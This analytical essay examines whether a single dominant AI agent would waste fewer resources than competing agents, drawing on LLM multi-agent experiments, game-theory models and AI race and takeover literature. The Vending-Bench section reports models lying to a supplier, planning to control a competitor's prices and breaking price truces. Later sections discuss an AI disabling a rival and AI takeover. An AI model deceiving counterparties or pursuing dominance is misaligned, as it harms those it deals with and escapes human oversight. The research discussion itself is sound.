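A rough calculation shows why such a small difference in patience matters. In the study, 1 kWh bought from the grid counts as a loss of 1, and 1 kWh switched off counts as a loss of 0.5. An agent that stops saving its half kWh therefore gains 0.25 a night. If the other three keep saving, the reserve lasts roughly another 30 rounds. After that, the agent has to switch off 2.75 kWh every night, a loss of about 1.4. At a discount factor of 0.95, that later loss is as bad as losing 0.30 a night from now on, which is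 more than the 0.25 gain, so the agent does better to keep saving. At 0.90, it is only as bad as losing 0.06 a night, so the agent stops saving.

If the models' patience had been 0.95, rivalry alone should not have made them drain the reserve. At 0.90, rivalry would have made them drain it, whereas a single controller would have saved it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimizers, but add that poor planning, a weak grasp of how the reserve refills or a failure to coordinate could produce the same behavior.

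I think the calculation overstates how well patient rivals would preserve the reserve. Each ideal agent must pick fixed proportions at the start, such as always requesting 80% of what it lacks, and can't take more when the reserve is fuller. That kind of reaction caused the overuse in the fish war, so rivals who were free to react might well drain the reserve even at 0.95. The borderline at 0.94 is also approximate, because the solver accepted a solution when no agent could gain more than about 5% by changing its plan.

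The hidden length of the run could also make an agent impatient. An agent that gave each round a 10% chance of being the last would act as if its discount factor were 0.90, whatever its goals. But 24 rounds were enough for saving to leave the group better off. A group that switches off 2 kWh a night gives up about 46 kWh over the run, whereas a group that saves nothing at 120% runs out in round 14 and is then short by about 110 kWh.

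### Asking for whatever is missing

That last figure comes from a rule much simpler than any optimization. Under this rule, each household stores all its spare energy, switches nothing off while the reserve lasts, and requests everything it still lacks. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not discuss this rule, but putting it into their equations gives the third column below.

| Demand relative to peak renewal | Self-interested agents at 0.90 | Asking for everything | Grok-4.3 |
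|---|---|---|---|
| 110% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 120% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 120%, with faster renewal and higher demand | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

With slow renewal, the rule and the impatient rivals do equally badly, and Grok matches both. With fast renewal, the rule and the rivals perform differently, because saving brings benefits sooner and even fairly impatient rivals would save more. Grok matches the rule in this case, which is evidence against a discount factor of 0.90. A still lower factor might fit, but Grok's requests also match the rule's, with both averaging 1.11 times peak renewal over the first 12 rounds at 120%.

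The rule also leaves the reserve at least half full for all 24 rounds when demand is 80% or 100% of peak renewal, so the good results in those conditions are not evidence of restraint.

Grok's agents could save energy when they had to. At 120%, the rule leaves them about 110 kWh short, but they bought only 28 kWh from the grid, so they must have switched off load to cover most of the difference. They apparently did so only once the reserve was empty.

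An agent that asks for whatever is missing would drain the reserve just as fast if it controlled all four households. But Grok may have followed this rule because it expected the others to take what it left, in which case it might have behaved quite differently as the sole controller. The experiment cannot show which is true because no model ever controlled all four households.

The other two models fit the rule less closely. GPT-5.4-mini requested about 6% less than the rule implies, which made the reserve last about six rounds longer. Gemini requested much more, 1.48 times peak renewal, perhaps because it put spare energy into the reserve and drew it out again, losing 5% in the process.

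The researchers repeated the 120% condition with the models set to reason for longer. Gemini's shortfall fell from 0.46 to 0.10. GPT's rose from 0.39 to 0.46, which could easily be chance, and Grok's did not change. Gemini had as many rivals as before, so most of its overuse must have come from something that longer reasoning could correct. Better information had similarly helped Moxnes's reindeer managers.

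These results all come from one set of instructions and three models, two of which are the small, cheap versions in their families. The agents also could not make agreements with each other, though real users of a shared stock often can.

### Copies that get in each other's way

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an influential earlier test of whether groups of language-model agents can preserve a renewable resource. Most groups failed, and newer results on the same test suggest that much of the loss can come from poor coordination rather than greed among rivals.

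*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of reasoning in GovSim. In one, each agent predicts what the others will do and picks its best response. In the other, each agent works out from the shared situation how the group should divide the work, and does the part that fits its role. The group's total gain was 207 when agents predicted one another and 400 when they reasoned from the shared situation. The same resource was available in both cases, so the groups that predicted one another missed nearly half of what they could have gained.

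Prediction is difficult to use for coordination between copies of one model because they tend to make the same choices. In a simpler test, two copies had ten steps to pick up eight balls, and if both reached for the same ball, neither got it. With randomness turned off, they kept choosing the same ball and never finished, even when one was called the leader and the other the follower. A lone agent picking up one ball per step would have needed eight steps.

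Choosing at random makes two agents less likely to pick the same ball, but doesn't prevent it. If they choose independently and with the same probabilities among K balls, they pick different ones with a probability of at most 1 − 1/K, which is 88% with eight balls left and 50% with two. On average they need about 5.7 steps to collect all eight, compared with 4 if they divide the balls between them.

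These two agents have the same goal and share the result, so they are not competing. If an observer removed one and the other then finished for the first time, the observer might well conclude that competition had kept it from finishing. Researchers who compare one agent with four can make the same mistake unless they separate the effects of conflicting goals from the effects of collisions.

### Bidding against a copy

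Agents can also stop competing while their rivals are still there. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. If agent i bids x_i and the resource is worth V to it, its profit is

V·x_i/(total bids) − x_i

which is Tullock's contest with m = 1. With V = 2 and two agents, each should bid 0.5 and make a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they get the same shares and each makes 0.9.

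When the instructions were to maximize profit in the current round only, the agents settled on the bids that theory predicts. When the instructions covered many rounds, the agents changed their bids slowly, and their final bids depended on their starting bids. When the instructions didn't give the number of rounds, the agents behaved erratically.

Bids fell sharply when a third set of instructions explained that lower bids would help everyone, recommended bidding well below the usual level, and told agents to punish any agent that took advantage. Yao and colleagues conclude that language-model agents tend to cooperate if given the opportunity. But these instructions also gave the agents a strategy for cooperating, so the result is better evidence that they can follow such a strategy than that they would think of one themselves.

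In one round, an agent that had bid 0.1 against the other's 0.2 expected the other to lower its bid to 0.1, so that each could make a profit of 0.9. If the other agent valued the resource equally, it was already making 1.13, so matching the lower bid would have reduced its profit. The agents' restraint in bidding depended on each expecting the other to care about later rounds or about both agents' profits.

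Yao and colleagues describe the agents as giving some weight θ to the others' profits. For two identical agents, this makes the best bid

(1 − θ)V/4

Here θ is the weight each bidder gives the other's profit. At θ = 0, the two are ordinary rivals and bid 0.5. At θ = 1, each treats the other's profit as its own and bids almost nothing, as a sole owner of both would. A bid of 0.1 corresponds to θ = 0.8, so by this measure the instructions removed about four fifths of the rivalry, even though there were still two bidders.

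The effect was fragile. In the formula that Yao and colleagues fitted to the agents' reasoning, θ shrinks steadily as the last round approaches and drops sharply when another agent bids too much. Agents in larger groups did not reach the cooperative result when they could see only the total of all bids. The households sharing the reserve had even less information, since they could see only how much energy was left.

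### Agents with nobody to race

The chess-playing robot and the Bit Universe agent, which sought more resources even when alone, were thought experiments. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, each by itself. Both date from 2024 and are far weaker than current models. Each model played each of four simple games ten times, for 100 steps each time.

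In one game, the model harvests a renewable stock that nobody else can touch. If it takes h from a stock of P, the next stock is

(P − h + 1)^1.1

up to a limit of 20. With a full stock, it can take 5 units at every step forever. GPT-4o mini usually let the stock fill up and then took too little. In one run it ended by repeating 2, 3, 4 over and over, an average of 3 units per step where it could have had 5. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much too early, which slowed the regrowth.

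With the same resource and no rivals, Claude 3.5 Haiku was too fast and the other model was too slow. Testing only Claude 3.5 Haiku, and only in a group, would have made its excessive speed look like a response to competition.

In another game, the model should keep two quantities close to 100. Taking more of either earns a small reward, but being more than 10 away from the target brings a penalty of 10 for each unit of difference. The models often managed this for dozens of steps and then let one quantity keep growing. In the most extreme run that Pihlakas and Kuriakose show, GPT-4o mini kept adding to one quantity until it was almost 11,000 above its target. In one of the last steps, it earned 325 for what it took and lost about 110,000 for the excess.

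This looks like the limitless accumulation that Bostrom expected of a lone superintelligence, but the behavior ruined GPT-4o mini's score. Both models also did well when they had only one quantity to control, so they were able to stop when they had enough.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the model continues the pattern of its own recent actions without taking their results into account, and that it defaults to maximizing under uncertainty. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Whatever the cause, the behavior is a vulnerability in Omohundro's sense, and it appeared without a competitor.

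### The same business, alone and in competition

The closest thing to a test with and without rivals is a simulated vending-machine business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs the business alone for one simulated year and is scored on the money in its account at the end. In *Vending-Bench Arena*, several models run machines at the same location.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results for three models in both the solo and Arena versions of the benchmark. Each model did six solo runs, starting each with $500, and the three then played four Arena games against each other.

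| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three agents made less money when they had competitors. The difference for Opus may be mostly chance, since there were only four Arena games and solo results vary a lot. Andon Labs reports an average balance of $11,182, plus or minus $2,094, for the earlier Claude Opus 5.

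A lower balance doesn't necessarily mean that money was wasted. If the machines competed by cutting prices, the missing money went to customers. It would be waste if the models had spent it on, for example, stock they never sold or getting deliveries sooner than a lone owner would want them. The balances don't show how much was due to price cuts and how much to waste, or whether any of the models hurried.

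The two versions may also differ in more than the number of sellers. The three models together ended with $26,554 in the Arena, more than twice what an average model made alone, so the Arena is probably not the solo market split among three sellers.

Rivals did change what the models tried to do. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on buying supplies from it so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It was also the only one of the three models in its Arena games to propose fixing prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes later games in which Claude Opus 5 broke 11 price truces, while a GPT model broke two and the Chinese model Kimi broke one.

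Removing the competitors would end the truces and the betrayals, because a lone seller can't fix prices with anyone. A model would still have the same profit motive to lie to suppliers, as Fable 5 did when it falsely told one that another distributor had quoted less.

An agent can also behave erratically without competitors. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was running its business alone when it could not restock the machine. It sent urgent emails about imminent failure, announced that the business was closing, and later protested when it was still charged fees.

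### When unrelated goals collide

The vending machines compete by design, because they sell to the same customers. In 2022, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo asked whether agents would compete even if their goals were unrelated. In a series of simulations that began with *Instrumental convergence in single-agent systems*, they placed agents in small mazes and measured each position's power roughly as Turner and colleagues had defined it.

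As a single agent looked further ahead, fewer positions stood out as valuable, and these were central ones such as the middle of the maze. Harris and Suo then added a second agent with unrelated goals. Positions that gave one agent more power tended to give the other less, so the two usually had reason to get in each other's way until Harris and Suo made their goals similar enough.

Two agents with different final goals can therefore become rivals, because both need the same central positions to reach them. But a position in a maze can't be used up faster or slower, so these simulations measure what agents have reason to want and don't measure how many resources they would use up to get it early.

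### The missing experiment

To measure how much of an AI agent's haste comes from competition, an experiment would have to change only the number of independent controllers and keep the model, goal and resource the same. The four households and their reserve would suit this experiment.

In one version, a single session of the model would run all four households. In another, four separate sessions would run one each. Every session would get the same instruction, to keep the households it controls supplied. Every session would also see the readings of all four households, because otherwise the single controller would know more than the separate ones. The four sessions together would get the same amount of reasoning as the single one, since Gemini did much better when it could think for longer.

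A third version would use four separate sessions, each trying to keep all four households supplied. Their goals would not conflict, but they could still get in each other's way, like the copies reaching for the same ball. Each explanation for the drained reserve predicts a different pattern of results.

| Why the model drains the reserve | One controller | Four with a shared goal | Four with separate goals |
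|---|---|---|---|
| It asks for whatever is missing | Drains it | Drain it | Drain it |
| Copies fail to coordinate | Preserves it | Drain it | Drain it |
| Rivals take what it leaves | Preserves it | Preserve it | Drain it |

Ten runs of each version would probably be enough to detect a 0.15 difference in average shortfall, judging by how much GPT's and Gemini's results varied between runs.

The experimenters should also control the agents' patience. In some runs they could tell the agents that each round has a 5% chance of being the last, and in others a 10% chance. An agent that cares equally about every round it gets to play should then act with a discount factor of 0.95 or 0.90. Testing these more and less patient agents with and without rivals would reproduce the four cases of the deposit.

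The reserve can't yet be used to test speed against efficiency directly, because an agent can take too much but can't give up energy to withdraw faster. A direct test could let each session choose between a slow withdrawal that loses 5% of the energy and a fast one that loses 40%, with fast requests served first. A single controller would gain nothing by going first, because it gets all the energy anyway. Any energy that four rivals lost beyond the single controller's losses would be waste in the sense used here.

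Experimenters could also tell a single controller that a second controller has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but never add it. If the first controller sped up, the threat of competition alone would be the cause.

Finally, they could start with four rivals and remove three halfway through, giving the remaining session control of all the households. They would first refill the reserve to 30 kWh so that this session didn't start with a shortage. They would also start a fresh session at the same point, with the same reserve but no history. The models in *BioBlue* tended to repeat their past actions, so a session that had competed for 12 rounds might keep drawing quickly after its rivals were gone. The difference between how fast it and the fresh session drew would measure how much of its speed came from habit.

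## One dominant agent or many

The claim that a single dominant AI agent (a singleton) would waste less than several competing agents rests on an argument that nobody has yet tested experimentally. Rivals force one another to hurry, which wastes resources, and a singleton has no rivals. Bostrom argued more broadly that a good singleton would solve coordination problems that many independent agencies may be unable to solve, though he allowed that a singleton could also be bad or neutral.

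### Testing the argument

Rivals often make one another hurry, but only if they would lose something by waiting. The two patent racers spent 25 units, while one owner of both projects spent 2.2. Owners of separate mines, though, may dig no faster than a monopolist, and a racer with a clear lead slows down even with its rivals still in the race.

Hurrying usually uses more resources, but the extra cost can be tiny, as it probably would be for speed alone in space.

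A singleton may also have potential rivals, such as distant aliens or its own colonies once they are out of contact. It probably had actual rivals before it became a singleton.

Even if every step of the argument holds, a true sole owner avoids only the waste caused by rivalry, and it may still use up a lot. At the deposit, a patient sole owner would keep 95 units of energy and an impatient one 60. Two patient agents racing for the deposit would keep at most 60 between them, but with a secure border down the middle, they could dig slowly and keep 95.

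The number of agents doesn't determine how patient they are, how secure their claims are, or what they want the energy for. A patient singleton might, for example, use all 95 units to compute digits of pi.

### The cost of becoming the only agent

The argument compares a world that already has a singleton with one that will never have one. But several agents may want to become the singleton, and they could use up the savings before any of them succeeds.

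The legal scholar Richard Posner described this problem for ordinary monopolies in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974). He assumed that anyone can try to become a monopolist, and that firms keep spending on the attempt until another dollar adds only a dollar to their expected gain. Ten firms with equal chances of winning a monopoly worth $1 million would each spend $100,000, or $1 million in total. Posner thought economists had largely overlooked this cost because the winner looks very profitable and the nine losers bear most of it.

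Some of the spending may only transfer money rather than use up resources. If contestants bid up the pay of a few scarce engineers, the engineers keep part of the money. A bribe is also a transfer, but Posner pointed out that people will use up resources trying to become the official who receives it.

The prize in a contest for dominance is much larger than the resources saved by ending rivalry. Suppose 1,000 units of resources are within reach, and rivalry among several agents would use up 50 of them. A singleton would save those 50. But the winner of the contest would control all 1,000, so each contestant may be willing to use far more than 50 to win.

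But as in the contest for 100 galaxies, contestants can use up only what they already have. An early contest on Earth would therefore consume very little of the universe's matter, while a later one between established powers in space might consume much more.

Competing agents can also take risks to gain speed, and their holdings don't limit how much risk they can take. If the contest adds a 20% chance of losing everything, the expected loss is 200 of the 1,000 units, four times what the singleton would save. In this example, the contest leaves more on average only if it adds less than a 5% chance of losing everything.

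### Racing by taking risks

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled a contest in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI and can gain speed by giving up safety. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

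A team values its own success at 1 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't mind who succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all the teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s·e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s·e/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

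s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. A lone team has nobody to beat and always chooses complete safety.

The number of teams and the enmity between them affect the race's safety only through the product of the two, so halving the enmity among four teams makes the race exactly as safe as removing two of them.

The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

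| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability. When they know everyone's capability, the leader goes only fast enough to deter the second team from trying to overtake it. It therefore chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability. A leader far enough ahead takes no risks, much like the leader in a patent race.

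More teams can make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, e is 0.5 and μ is 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams. They also suggest building trust and sharing discoveries, which would lower the enmity between teams (e) without reducing their number. Their model assumes that every team loses equally from a disaster and that taking fewer precautions always makes a team faster. But if careless work broke down and had to be redone, a team would have less reason to cut corners.

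Such a contest may not end with a single winner. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe a leading AI that could permanently disable a later one if it attacks before the other can defend itself. One agent ends up dominant if

attack time < lag + defense time

Suppose the follower is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare its defense, so the leader has 18 days to prepare an attack. If the attack takes 30 days to prepare, both agents survive. Even a leader that would be patient once in charge therefore has a strong reason to cut those 30 days to 17, and the follower has a reason to rush its defense.

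### When competition decides the future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks what could prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which supported more people on the same land than hunting and gathering did. Farmers therefore tended to win fights over territory, and farming spread even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers.

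He says a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong advantage for defense over attack could prevent such a future. None of these guarantees that people will choose well, but without at least one of them he finds it hard to see how people could choose at all.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of no world government, a 50% chance of no strong coordination if there is no such government, and a 50% chance of no strong defensive advantage if both are missing. Multiplying these gives a 15% chance that all three are missing. If competition always decides the future in that case, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 15%, leaving aside extinction and AI takeover. Assadi argues that people need to be very confident about at least one of the three before they can dismiss the possibility, though he doesn't argue for particular numbers.

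A world government would also have to last. Assadi notes that if it broke up after a million years, it would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable.

He asks which goals end up in control, whereas the argument from waste is about how many resources competition uses up. Competition could eliminate every goal that slows an agent down while using up almost nothing, and two agents whose goals never change could still use up a great deal competing with each other.

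### Claims, bargains and defenses

Several agents can stop racing if each has a claim that the others respect. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did this in the 1970s. They limited the number of licenses, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one spot over every day, and the fishers themselves watched for cheating. As with individual fishing quotas, the fishers still had rivals but gained less by rushing.

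Agents could also agree on a pace. Suppose the two patient agents at the deposit agree to dig slowly, share the 95 units, and spend 10 units inspecting each other. They keep 85 in total, compared with at most 60 if they race. A patient singleton would keep all 95, so its advantage over the agreement is only the 10 units spent on inspections.

A bargain that both sides prefer to war can still be hard to keep. Suppose two powers dispute 100 units, a war would destroy 20 of them, and both agree that the first power has a 60% chance of winning. The first can expect 48 units from a war and the second 32, so both would prefer a peaceful split of 60 to 40. But once the first power has its 60 units, it may be strong enough to demand more, and if the second expects this, it may fight now instead of accepting the split.

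One remedy Assadi discusses is escrow, in which a third party holds a deposit and keeps it if the depositor breaks the agreement. If the first power could gain another 15 units by breaking its word, a deposit of 20 should deter it. The two sides still have to find a third party that they both trust and that neither can rob.

The two sides could also build "treaty bots" together, robots that enforce the agreement on both of them. Each side would have to be sure the other had not hidden a trick in the design. In 2015, a programming contest asked for software that would appear to verify nuclear disarmament honestly while secretly letting one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

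Some writers expect advanced AI agents to solve this problem by showing each other their code. Assadi is not convinced, because if those agents resemble today's machine-learning systems, they may learn little more about one another's intentions from code than we would from a brain scan. An agent might redesign itself to be easier to read, but technology might equally make deception easier.

Two agents could also merge without a fight. *Paths to singleton* suggests that if the weaker agent held 30% of their combined resources, it might surrender if the stronger one rewrote its own goals to spend up to 30% of the total on what the weaker one wants. The merged agent's goals would then be a compromise. According to the same piece, weaker agents might instead band together to punish conquest, or make their machines useless to a conqueror.

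Agents with strong defenses need to trust each other less. Assadi's example is the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, who kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe may separate groups of galaxies in the same way. But defense protects what an agent already has, and it can make a race for unclaimed territory worse because whoever arrives first can keep it forever.

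### Can patient agents keep up?

If some agents refuse to stop racing, a patient agent could copy them, which is the idea behind strategy-stealing. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) applied this idea to people facing AI systems with the wrong goals. Under this assumption, whatever such a system could do to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something corresponding and gain about as much influence. They would gather energy just as fast as the AI system and then use it for their own purposes.

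Christiano treated this as a premise for other arguments and discussed ways it could fail. If it holds, a patient agent keeps its share by copying its rivals, but copying doesn't reduce waste. When an aggressive rival burns half of what it owns, the patient agent has to burn half of its own resources too.

Copying can also leave an agent worse off. In the contest for a second galaxy, two identical agents each burned 0.25 of a galaxy and ended up with 0.75. If agent B enjoys expanding, so that burning resources bothers it only half as much, B burns 0.44 and agent A does best to burn 0.22. A then gets a third of the second galaxy and ends up with 0.61. If A copied B exactly, it would get half of the second galaxy but end up with only 0.56, because the extra resources it burned would outweigh the larger share.

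In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that people make mistakes and may not understand a clever strategy well enough to copy it. He argued that an AI that respects its users' mistakes will do worse than one that just pursues a goal. Christiano replied that the AI could serve its users' deeper preferences, such as their wish to stay in control of whatever it acquired for them. But he also worried that people might hand their resources to AI systems with the wrong goals.

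Wei Dai has also argued that some agents can gain by threatening destruction, while others can't make that threat credibly. In a game that illustrates this, at most one of two agents, A and B, can win. A gets 3 if it wins, 2 if B wins, and 0 if both lose. B gets 3 if it wins and 0 otherwise. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives whoever presses it a 60% chance of winning; otherwise both lose. If A passes, B has the same options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

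If A passes, B will press the button, because a 60% chance of getting 3 is worth 1.8 to B, while passing is worth only 1.5. Passing is therefore worth 1.2 to A, pressing first is worth 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders.

Both agents have the same button, but B wins everything because A cares about what happens if it loses. If A cared as little as B, it would press the button, with a 40% chance of destroying everything. Neither agent destroys anything in the actual game, so low waste doesn't show that they shared fairly or that the threat had no effect.

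This kind of threat requires an outcome that is bad for both sides. If whatever one side loses always goes to the other, no such threat is possible, and copying works much better. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a losing agent could destroy a large part of what everyone wants.

### What a singleton might do badly

An agent that wants energy has a reason to avoid waste even without rivals, because it loses every unit it wastes. People often expect an organization without competitors to become wasteful. Economists have made a version of this claim, that monopolies let their costs rise, but Posner saw no firm theoretical basis for it.

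But an agent that wants to be efficient may still be bad at it. The lone managers in the fishery experiment bought too many boats, and a language model playing alone far overshot its target. When there are several agents, comparison with a better method may reveal a bad one, and an agent that keeps using the bad one will probably fall behind. A singleton has to discover its mistakes by itself, and each one can affect everything it controls.

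Parts of a singleton may also compete with each other. If five departments lobby for a yearly budget of 100 units under Tullock's formula with m = 1, they together spend 80 units on lobbying, even though the singleton has no outside rivals. If the singleton noticed the problem, it could prevent it by fixing the shares in advance.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a nearer-term version of this choice, which is whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence. A merger would reduce racing between companies, but perhaps not by much, since teams inside the project could still race and governments could regulate the companies without merging them. It would also end any competition to be safer, which now gives companies some reason to publish safety research and look for faults in one another's systems.

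The effect on the race with China is unclear as well. Pooling computing power might lengthen the American lead, and a country with a long lead can slow down at the most dangerous point without losing it. But China might respond by merging its own projects. If the merger gained the United States six months and China's response gained China eight, the lead would shrink by two months. More bureaucracy and less innovation could shrink it further.

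Forethought guesses that centralizing would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses how uncertain this is. A single project could have checks and balances and sell access to outsiders, but only as a matter of policy, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive.

### Facts and values in the dispute

Wei Dai also describes the opposite approach in comments on Christiano's post. If people can't keep up by copying, it may make more sense to seek an advantage large enough to prevent AI systems with the wrong goals from arising, or to get the world's governments to prevent them together. Whether copying works is mostly a question of fact, as are the relative speeds of attack and defense, whether AI agents can verify one another's promises, and how much extra territory an agent gets by burning more resources.

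Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If only one is created, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. In a large population, about a tenth would share humanity's values, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this is safer, as long as the superintelligences don't fight one another for long.

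Suppose each AI agent has an independent 10% chance of serving human values, and the choice is between one dominant agent and 20 agents with equal resources whose rivalry would waste 5% of all resources. Someone who wants as many resources as possible to serve human values should slightly prefer the single agent, because the expected share is 10% rather than 9.5%. Someone who mainly wants humanity to have at least one powerful ally should strongly prefer the 20, because the chance of that is 88% rather than 10%.

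If all 20 were copies of one model, they would probably have the same faults, and the chance of having at least one ally could fall back to about 10%. Whether their faults are independent is an empirical question. But measuring the waste more accurately would not settle whether to accept a lower average in return for a better chance of having an ally, because that depends on values.
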